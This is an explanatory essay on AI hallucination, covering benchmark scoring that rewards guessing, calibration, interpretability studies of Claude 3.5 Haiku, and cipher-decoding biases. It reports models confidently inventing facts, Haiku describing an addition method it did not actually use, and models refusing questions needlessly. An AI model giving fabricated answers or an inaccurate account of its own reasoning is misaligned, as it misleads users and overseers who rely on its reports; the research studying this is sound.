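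Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten influential tests that featured on leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real user questions on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer. Some tests do reward abstention. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But such tests seldom appear on the main leaderboards.

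Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. A change that makes a model abstain more often will usually lower its accuracy, which makes the model look worse. Post-training on an automatic check for correctness should also discourage abstention if the check scores abstentions and errors alike as zero. This account is plausible, and Google did advertise Gemini 3 with its SimpleQA accuracy. However, the paper's evidence is about what the tests reward, and it doesn't show that they caused any particular model to guess.

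### Putting a price on errors

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess with a 10 per cent chance earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, and abstaining is clearly better. In general, with a probability p of being right and a penalty L for an error, the average score is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call that threshold t. Turning the formula round gives the penalty a tester needs for any chosen threshold:

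L = t / (1 − t)

If a right answer earns 1 mark and an abstention earns 0, a penalty of 1 for errors makes guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention, where t is the desired threshold written as a fraction, such as 0.75.

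Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A student normally knows whether an exam has negative marking and guesses accordingly, whereas a model usually gets only the question. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add open rubrics to the main existing tests. In OpenAI's summary of the research, they argue that a separate hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

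To see how the rubric changes a developer's incentives, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four models in February 2026. The model answers the same question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. If they agree, the program returns the first answer; otherwise, it returns "I don't know". This check would probably have stopped DeepSeek-V3 from giving a birthday for Kalai, since its three attempts produced three different dates.

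The table shows the results on SimpleQA with no rubric in the question. The paper reports accuracy and the average score with a penalty of 1, and subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
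| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. Of the answers GPT-5 still gave, 75 per cent were right, up from 53 per cent. Most users would surely prefer this, but accuracy over all questions fell for all four models, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave the check out. The check also needs two answers and a comparison for every question, and it misses any error that a model makes the same way both times.

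When the question stated the scoring rule, the check no longer lowered any model's score. At a stated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. At a stated penalty of zero, which is ordinary accuracy, GPT-5's score rose from 0.50 to 0.51 with the check, whereas it had fallen from 0.49 to 0.42 when the question did not include the rule.

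The zero-penalty question included an instruction always to guess, so the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can build a system that abstains when errors are heavily penalized and guesses when they carry no penalty, without scoring worse under either rule. Because the model never abstained in the zero-penalty test, the result does not show that abstaining leaves accuracy unchanged.

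The rubric also helped without any check. When the question stated the penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from the opposite instruction, to guess, which raised its accuracy from 37 to 46 per cent. So, like GPT-5-mini, it had been holding back answers that were sometimes right.

### What the AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" measures

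One widely followed test now counts errors separately. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed to measure both how many facts a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, and they cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

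wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, whether it answered wrongly or declined. A model that gets 98 questions right and 2 wrong has a rate of 100 per cent. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10 per cent, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

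Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

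GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59 per cent is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that most of its answers are false. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. The article gives Google's older Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, which can't both be shares of the same total. The model was wrong on 88 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, or about 40 per cent of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 in the same article.

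The same arithmetic works for newer models. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Combining this score with the accuracy or the hallucination rate gives the rest of the table. The last column applies a penalty of 3 to the same answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
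|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |

Ranking the models by accuracy reverses their ranking by net score. Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Carbon has the higher net score once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about half the credit for a right one. Neither accuracy nor the hallucination rate alone is enough to choose between them.

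Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the first archived versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, a figure OpenAI later changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51 per cent for the same model. A gap this large evidently comes from different questions or definitions. Even the rise from 51 per cent to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra may be weak evidence that the newer model hallucinates more, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions between the two measurements.

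Within a single version of the test, though, models have clearly improved. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leading models of autumn 2026 give far more right answers than wrong, even though the questions are now harder.

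Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, the kind of headline ranking that Kalai and colleagues want to change. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10 per cent and the share of non-hallucinated responses (100 per cent minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5 per cent. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and declines the rest, one more right answer would add 0.01 points to its index score, and one wrong answer would subtract 0.0125. A guess therefore raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 56 per cent, whereas under plain accuracy any chance above zero would be enough.

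This already seems to matter for rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high place in an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Other tests have also changed. The *Decision Index v2.1* from Artificial Analysis includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, with an added option to decline. The firm's version of a test of legal work gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Still, most of the Intelligence Index measures other abilities. Rates ranged from 4 to about 69 per cent among leading models in the same autumn, so developers seem to have a lot of freedom in how much guessing they allow.

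### How well assistants estimate their chance of being right

To abstain at the right moments, a model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, which can be easier than producing the answer. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in it, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

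Early results suggested that models have much of the information they need to tell when they might be wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and others at Anthropic, 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A post-trained model looked badly calibrated, but adjusting its temperature largely corrected this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed good calibration on part of MMLU before post-training and much poorer calibration after it.

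The confidence that assistants state in words or percentages has looked less well calibrated than those token probabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, all reported accuracies were below 30 per cent in mid-2025, and Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent. For example, a model that is right on 15 per cent of the questions but always claims to be 90 per cent sure has an error of 75 points. The exam exaggerates the problem somewhat because its compilers sought questions that leading models got wrong, so even a model with sensible confidence on ordinary questions would look overconfident. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy on the more ordinary questions of MMLU, though their method exaggerates overconfidence too.

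The SimpleQA experiment tests models' confidence without asking them for a percentage. If a model is told that an error loses 3 points, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right, so more than 75 per cent of its answers should be correct. Without the consistency check, all four models had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9. This means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at a penalty of 9. They would have scored better by declining every question. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

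Better calibration would not by itself stop hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that always answers correctly but states the same confidence never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100 per cent. Confidence estimates are useful only when the model, or the program around it, uses them to decide whether to withhold or qualify an answer.

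They even expect a good assistant to be poorly calibrated in the sense used in their pretraining theorem, because answering "I don't know" where the training text would give a date means departing from the frequencies in that text. Some of the miscalibration that post-training causes may therefore be desirable. The overconfidence in the SimpleQA experiment was undesirable, however, because it lost the models points under a rule they had been given.

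### When nobody states a penalty

People who ask an assistant a question rarely say how much a wrong answer would matter, so Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. People also often want a best guess. A programmer can run a suggested fix and see within seconds whether it works, and Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts which may fail are useful in coding.

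This is a good objection to using one penalty everywhere. A wrong expansion of PGGB is usually harmless, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could injure someone, especially if it is too high. But right-or-wrong grading also uses one penalty everywhere, which is zero. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one in the December 2025 version that the paper cites. Any penalty above zero respects that order, whereas right-or-wrong grading gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer.

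When a user wants a guess, a model can give one and say that it is unsure. "Possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I'm not sure" would have been more useful than a refusal or the answers the three assistants gave. The SimpleQA experiment has no category for such a reply, because it counts answers only as right, wrong or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to cover hedged answers too. These would be harder to grade, and the hedges would have to match the real chance of error, to which current models' stated confidence is a poor guide.

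A more serious gap is that the experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training. A model trained on questions with stated penalties might learn to follow the rule when it sees one and keep guessing when it doesn't. Only a training experiment could settle this. Some models, such as GPT-5-mini, already abstain often without being told the penalty for an error, which gives some reason for optimism.

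GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions, and an assistant that declined that often in daily use would annoy many people. But the answers it withheld had only about a 9 per cent chance of being right. By the threshold formula, withholding them is better whenever a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

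## Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku: planning ahead and answering about half-known names

The answers that GPT-5-mini held back were mostly wrong, so something in the model must separate questions it can probably answer from questions it can't. The most detailed account of how this might work is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers found a mechanism that makes Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar names, and a case in which a familiar name wrongly switched it off. They also found that Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, which bears on an old dispute about whether a system that writes one token at a time can plan.

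### How the researchers traced a computation

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer in turn reads the list and adds to it. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, a block of artificial neurons, processes the information at each token separately. Examining individual neurons reveals little, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things.

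Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, made of 30 million units called features, to imitate the neuron blocks. Very few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of other features and the scores of possible next tokens. They then draw the strongest of these effects as a diagram.

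The diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The Dallas features also raise that score directly. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, this swap should not have produced the capital of another state.

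The method leaves most of the model unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports a test on prompts that a smaller, 18-layer model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The researchers' best imitation of that model chose the same next token as the original on half of these prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the imitation match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections. They also copy the attention patterns from the original, so a diagram shows what information moved from one word to another but not why.

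Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even there they captured a small fraction of the mechanism. They chose their published cases from these successes, so the cases are good evidence that a mechanism operates on some prompts but very little evidence of how often it does.

### Declining by default

Michael Batkin is an invented sportsman. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball" and a definition of the game. Some sport has to follow those words, and Haiku had no information about which one. In the chat format, the assistant apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

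In the diagram for the chat version, sport-related features still push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active by default, because features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant switch them on. "Unknown name" features, which seem to respond to names in general unless something suppresses them, add to the effect.

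Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to Jordan. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku then answers "basketball." Haiku therefore seems to decline by default, unless a familiar name or topic suppresses the "can't answer" features.

The researchers tested this by changing the features, with these results:

| Question | Change to the features | Haiku's response |
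|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | Declines |
| Batkin's sport | Boost "known answer" | Names an apparently random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Boost "unknown name" | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | None | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost "known answer" | Invents an answer |
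| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a paper Karpathy didn't write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" | Declines |

Haiku credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, is less famous, and Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active, more weakly than for Jordan but evidently strongly enough to lift the block.

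The mechanism therefore responds to whether the name is familiar, not to whether the model has the requested fact. The two usually go together, since text that mentions a person often includes the facts people ask about. With a half-known name, however, the model can recognize the name but lack the fact. It then gives the likeliest title it can produce, in the same tone as a correct one. This might also be why three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, though nobody has traced those answers. Recognizing a name also doesn't stop the model from attributing one famous person's work to another, and it can lead to false claims that harm real people.

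The table shows that boosting the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although it should have if the features worked as the diagram suggests. Most of the other changes worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, which seems right.

### The same mechanism in other models

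Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

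When Ferrando and colleagues strongly boosted the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, which has about 2 billion parameters, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Boosting the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that the "unknown" feature reduces attention to the name in later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it, which may explain the effect. The features came from the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

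The dataset left out every name between known and unknown. This was a sensible way to get clean groups, but it removed cases like Karpathy.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) casts doubt on how much the models rely on these features in ordinary use. Che and Li repeated the strong boost on the small Gemma model and again got a large effect, with the share of declined questions rising from 33 to 79 per cent. When they instead set the "unknown" feature near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary text, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

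Another of their tests used things with two names, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free, also called BFP4F. Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by about 11 points. Copying the model's entire internal state at the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying only the value of the "known" feature recovered none of it. So the internal state contains the useful information, but not in that single feature. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features rather than single ones, so this doesn't refute their account of Haiku. But they too needed unnaturally strong changes, which can produce a refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

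*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between detecting an unknown name and acting on it. A simple classifier using the internal state of the same small Gemma model could perfectly separate questions about real things from questions about made-up ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" But when the researchers pushed the model's state in the direction that best separated the two groups, the model declined to answer less often and invented more answers.

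The broadest test, in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first token, the researchers took the highest score of any token that would begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any that would begin an admission such as "Unsure". A positive result predicts that the model will answer, and this matched what the model did in 97.6 per cent of cases. On questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text, the result was still positive 27 per cent of the time on average.

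They then worked out how much each component of the model contributed. The push to answer built up through roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, while the push to abstain came mostly after that and was often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying the components that favour abstention by up to three times cut unsupported answers from about 30 to 20 per cent but raised needless refusals from 32 to about 42 per cent. A small classifier using the components' separate contributions did much better, with needless refusals at about 13 per cent. Its advantage over the models' own decisions also held for two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

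This is close to the reverse of Haiku, which declines by default unless a familiar name overrides that. Both accounts may be correct. Nguyen and colleagues used different models and different questions, and many of their questions had familiar subjects but no available answer. Developers also vary widely in how much they train their models to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a panel in which some models often decline when they don't recognise a name and others always produce a confident-looking biography.

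In all these studies, the models contain usable information about whether a topic is unfamiliar to them. The evidence that a single mechanism turns this information into "I don't know" is much weaker, and it comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to produce a plausible line and select a rhyme when it reached the last word.

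Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write a different line that led naturally to "habit". The features also affected words earlier in the line, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with that word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had written about a peaceful night. With the "green" features inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

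A model that outputs one token at a time can still plan a rhyme in advance, because its computation isn't limited to choosing the next token. Later positions can use whatever the model has worked out at earlier ones, so training favours working out a rhyme early if that makes the whole line easier to predict.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for calling this planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Their simplest test asks the model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Among the Qwen3 models they tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got this right, while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the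 features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct.

Results for rhyme were weaker. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the models shaped the line to lead to the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found signs of a planned rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it tested. *What's the plan?* (2026) could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and by intervening at the last word of the previous line in all the models it tested.

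Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, could not reproduce the effect at the line break in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In the most thorough attempt, Jacopin replaced the model's whole internal state at that point with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, and the other studies support that reading.

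Even in Haiku, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the rest or their features failed to capture the planning. The planning they did find covers one short line of verse. This refutes the claim that a next-token predictor cannot plan at all, but doesn't show how far ahead such a model can plan.

### Do small errors add up?

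Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different objection to writing token by token. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance that 100 tokens are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. In his thread on the argument, LeCun accepts that training can lower the error rate but says it can't remove the problem. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can write with the same chance of success.

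The calculation is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. LeCun stated one of them on his slide, "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. He called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose that one answer in ten is about an unfamiliar subject and has 10 wrong tokens out of 100, while the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 90 per cent of the answers are correct.

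The other assumption is that a wrong token ruins everything after it. Fridman asked in reply whether a model might correct itself. A model that reasons step by step can write a wrong sum, check it, replace it and reach the right answer, even though its text contains an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula can be algebraically correct and still describe poorly the systems people actually run.

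Self-correction alone doesn't stop the chance of an error-free answer from falling exponentially with length. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 errors, its effective error rate per token falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Its chance of an error-free answer is then 99 per cent at 100 tokens, but back to 37 per cent at 10,000.

Checking the work in stages improves the odds much more. Take a proof of 100 steps, each 100 tokens long, and LeCun's error rate of 1 per cent per token. A model writing the whole proof in one go would avoid errors less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. Suppose instead that a program checks each step and the model rewrites any step that fails. Each attempt at a step succeeds 37 per cent of the time, so a step needs 2.7 attempts on average and the whole proof needs about 270 attempts at a step. The effort now grows in proportion to the length of the proof. This assumes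 that the steps can be checked one at a time and that every rewrite has the same chance of success, which is optimistic for hard mathematics.

Still, such systems produced major results in mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, though credit for the method is disputed. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof checker rejects a proof if even one step doesn't follow, so what a language model writes isn't bound to go wrong just because it is long.

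We can't infer the error rate of a single draft from these results, because the finished proof leaves out the wrong drafts. The results also come from a field where a program can detect mistakes. No program can check a sentence about Michael Batkin's sporting career in the same way, and a model that rereads its own answer may assign the same sport a high probability again.

### Stochastic parrots

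*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case against reading understanding into fluent text. Bender and her colleagues argued that a language model stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning because they are used to text written by people. Much of the paper covers other subjects, including the environmental and financial costs of large models. It also recommends that developers select and document their training data carefully instead of using everything on the web.

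Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that *Stochastic Parrots* presented many problems as dangers of size when smaller models share them. Evidence from inside the models raises a different objection. Likelihood still governs each choice of token, but "stitching together" is a poor description of the computation that produces the likelihoods. When researchers replaced Haiku's features for Texas with those for California, it gave California's capital, and when "rabbit" was unavailable, it built a new line around another word.

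Whether any of this involves meaning depends on how "meaning" is defined. If meaning requires contact with the world or an intention to communicate, a diagram of features can't settle the question. The point about readers also holds up well, because "pickleball" was a likely word after Batkin's name and only a reader could have taken it as information about a person.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features to estimate the sum and another to work out that it ends in 5, then combined the two results to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Their diagram of its computation showed no such procedure. They think that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and that it learned how to add in a separate process.

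## Ciphers, a car wash and two scientists: when the likely answer displaces the right one

Language models are better at tasks like adding two numbers or decoding a simple cipher when the right answer is likely text, and they often write something more familiar when it isn't. Yet these tasks have one right answer however often people write it down, and anyone who knows a cipher's rule can apply it to gibberish as well as to a news report.

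### Decoding likely and unlikely messages

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Suppose the shift is 3 and the coded message is FDW. Moving each letter back three places turns F into C, D into A and W into T, so the message is CAT. The same procedure decodes every message, whatever the shift.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some were ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make others, the researchers replaced words with improbable ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the word order ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences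 and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Trouble with spelling can't explain the gap, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly.

A model's accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 12 is no harder, but rot-13 is over 100 times more common on the web, where people use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers. Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

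McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The last term, how common the message is as text, matters if the model is even slightly unsure how the cipher works. In rot-13, the nonsense word STAZ becomes FGNM and the real word STAY becomes FGNL. Suppose a model is given FGNM and gives STAZ a 95 times higher chance than STAY of producing it. If STAY is 1,000 times more common in text than STAZ, the odds still favour STAY by 1,000 to 95, or more than 10 to 1. If the model had no uncertainty about the cipher, only one message would fit the code, and it wouldn't matter how common STAY was.

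McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for models, and their results support that well. They don't claim that models carry out this calculation or that models can't decode unlikely messages.

Memorisation is a competing explanation. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4o decoded all 25 of their English texts at a shift of 3, but only 28 per cent of their nonsense texts. They suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words, and this may well be part of the explanation. But at a shift of 9, which is much rarer on the web, GPT-4o decoded 68 per cent of the English texts and 32 per cent of the nonsense. A preference for likely words explains that gap more naturally than memorisation does.

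Models can also prefer one shift to another without evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model clearly favoured some over others. The favoured shifts differed from model to model, so they probably don't simply reflect how common each shift is on the web.

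### Writing out the steps

GPT-4 did much better when it decoded one letter at a time and wrote each letter down, but it still favoured likely words. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested it on seven-letter strings ranging from real words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With a shift of 13, it decoded 70 per cent of the most likely strings correctly and 26 per cent of the least likely.

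Because GPT-4 had written out its steps, the researchers could see where it went wrong. The table gives their results for 100 likely and 100 unlikely strings with a shift of 4.

| Letters GPT-4 wrote down | Final answer | Likely strings | Unlikely strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Right | 19 | 7 |
| All correct | Wrong | 7 | 14 |
| At least one wrong | Right | 34 | 1 |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 |

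GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly almost as often for unlikely strings (21 times) as for likely ones (26 times). Most of the difference in final accuracy arose when it combined the letters. In 14 of the 21 unlikely cases, it decoded every letter correctly but then wrote a different string. For likely words, departing from the decoded letters helped, since 34 times it reached the right word despite a wrong letter.

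Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was partly reasoning and partly relying on memory and probability. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, which can be undone by moving one place forward instead of 25 back. This pattern would be expected if each extra place added a chance of error. But accuracy also rose at the familiar shift of 13. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic.

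OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a stronger test because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on rot-13 was 47 per cent for the least likely sentences and 92 per cent for the most likely. o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

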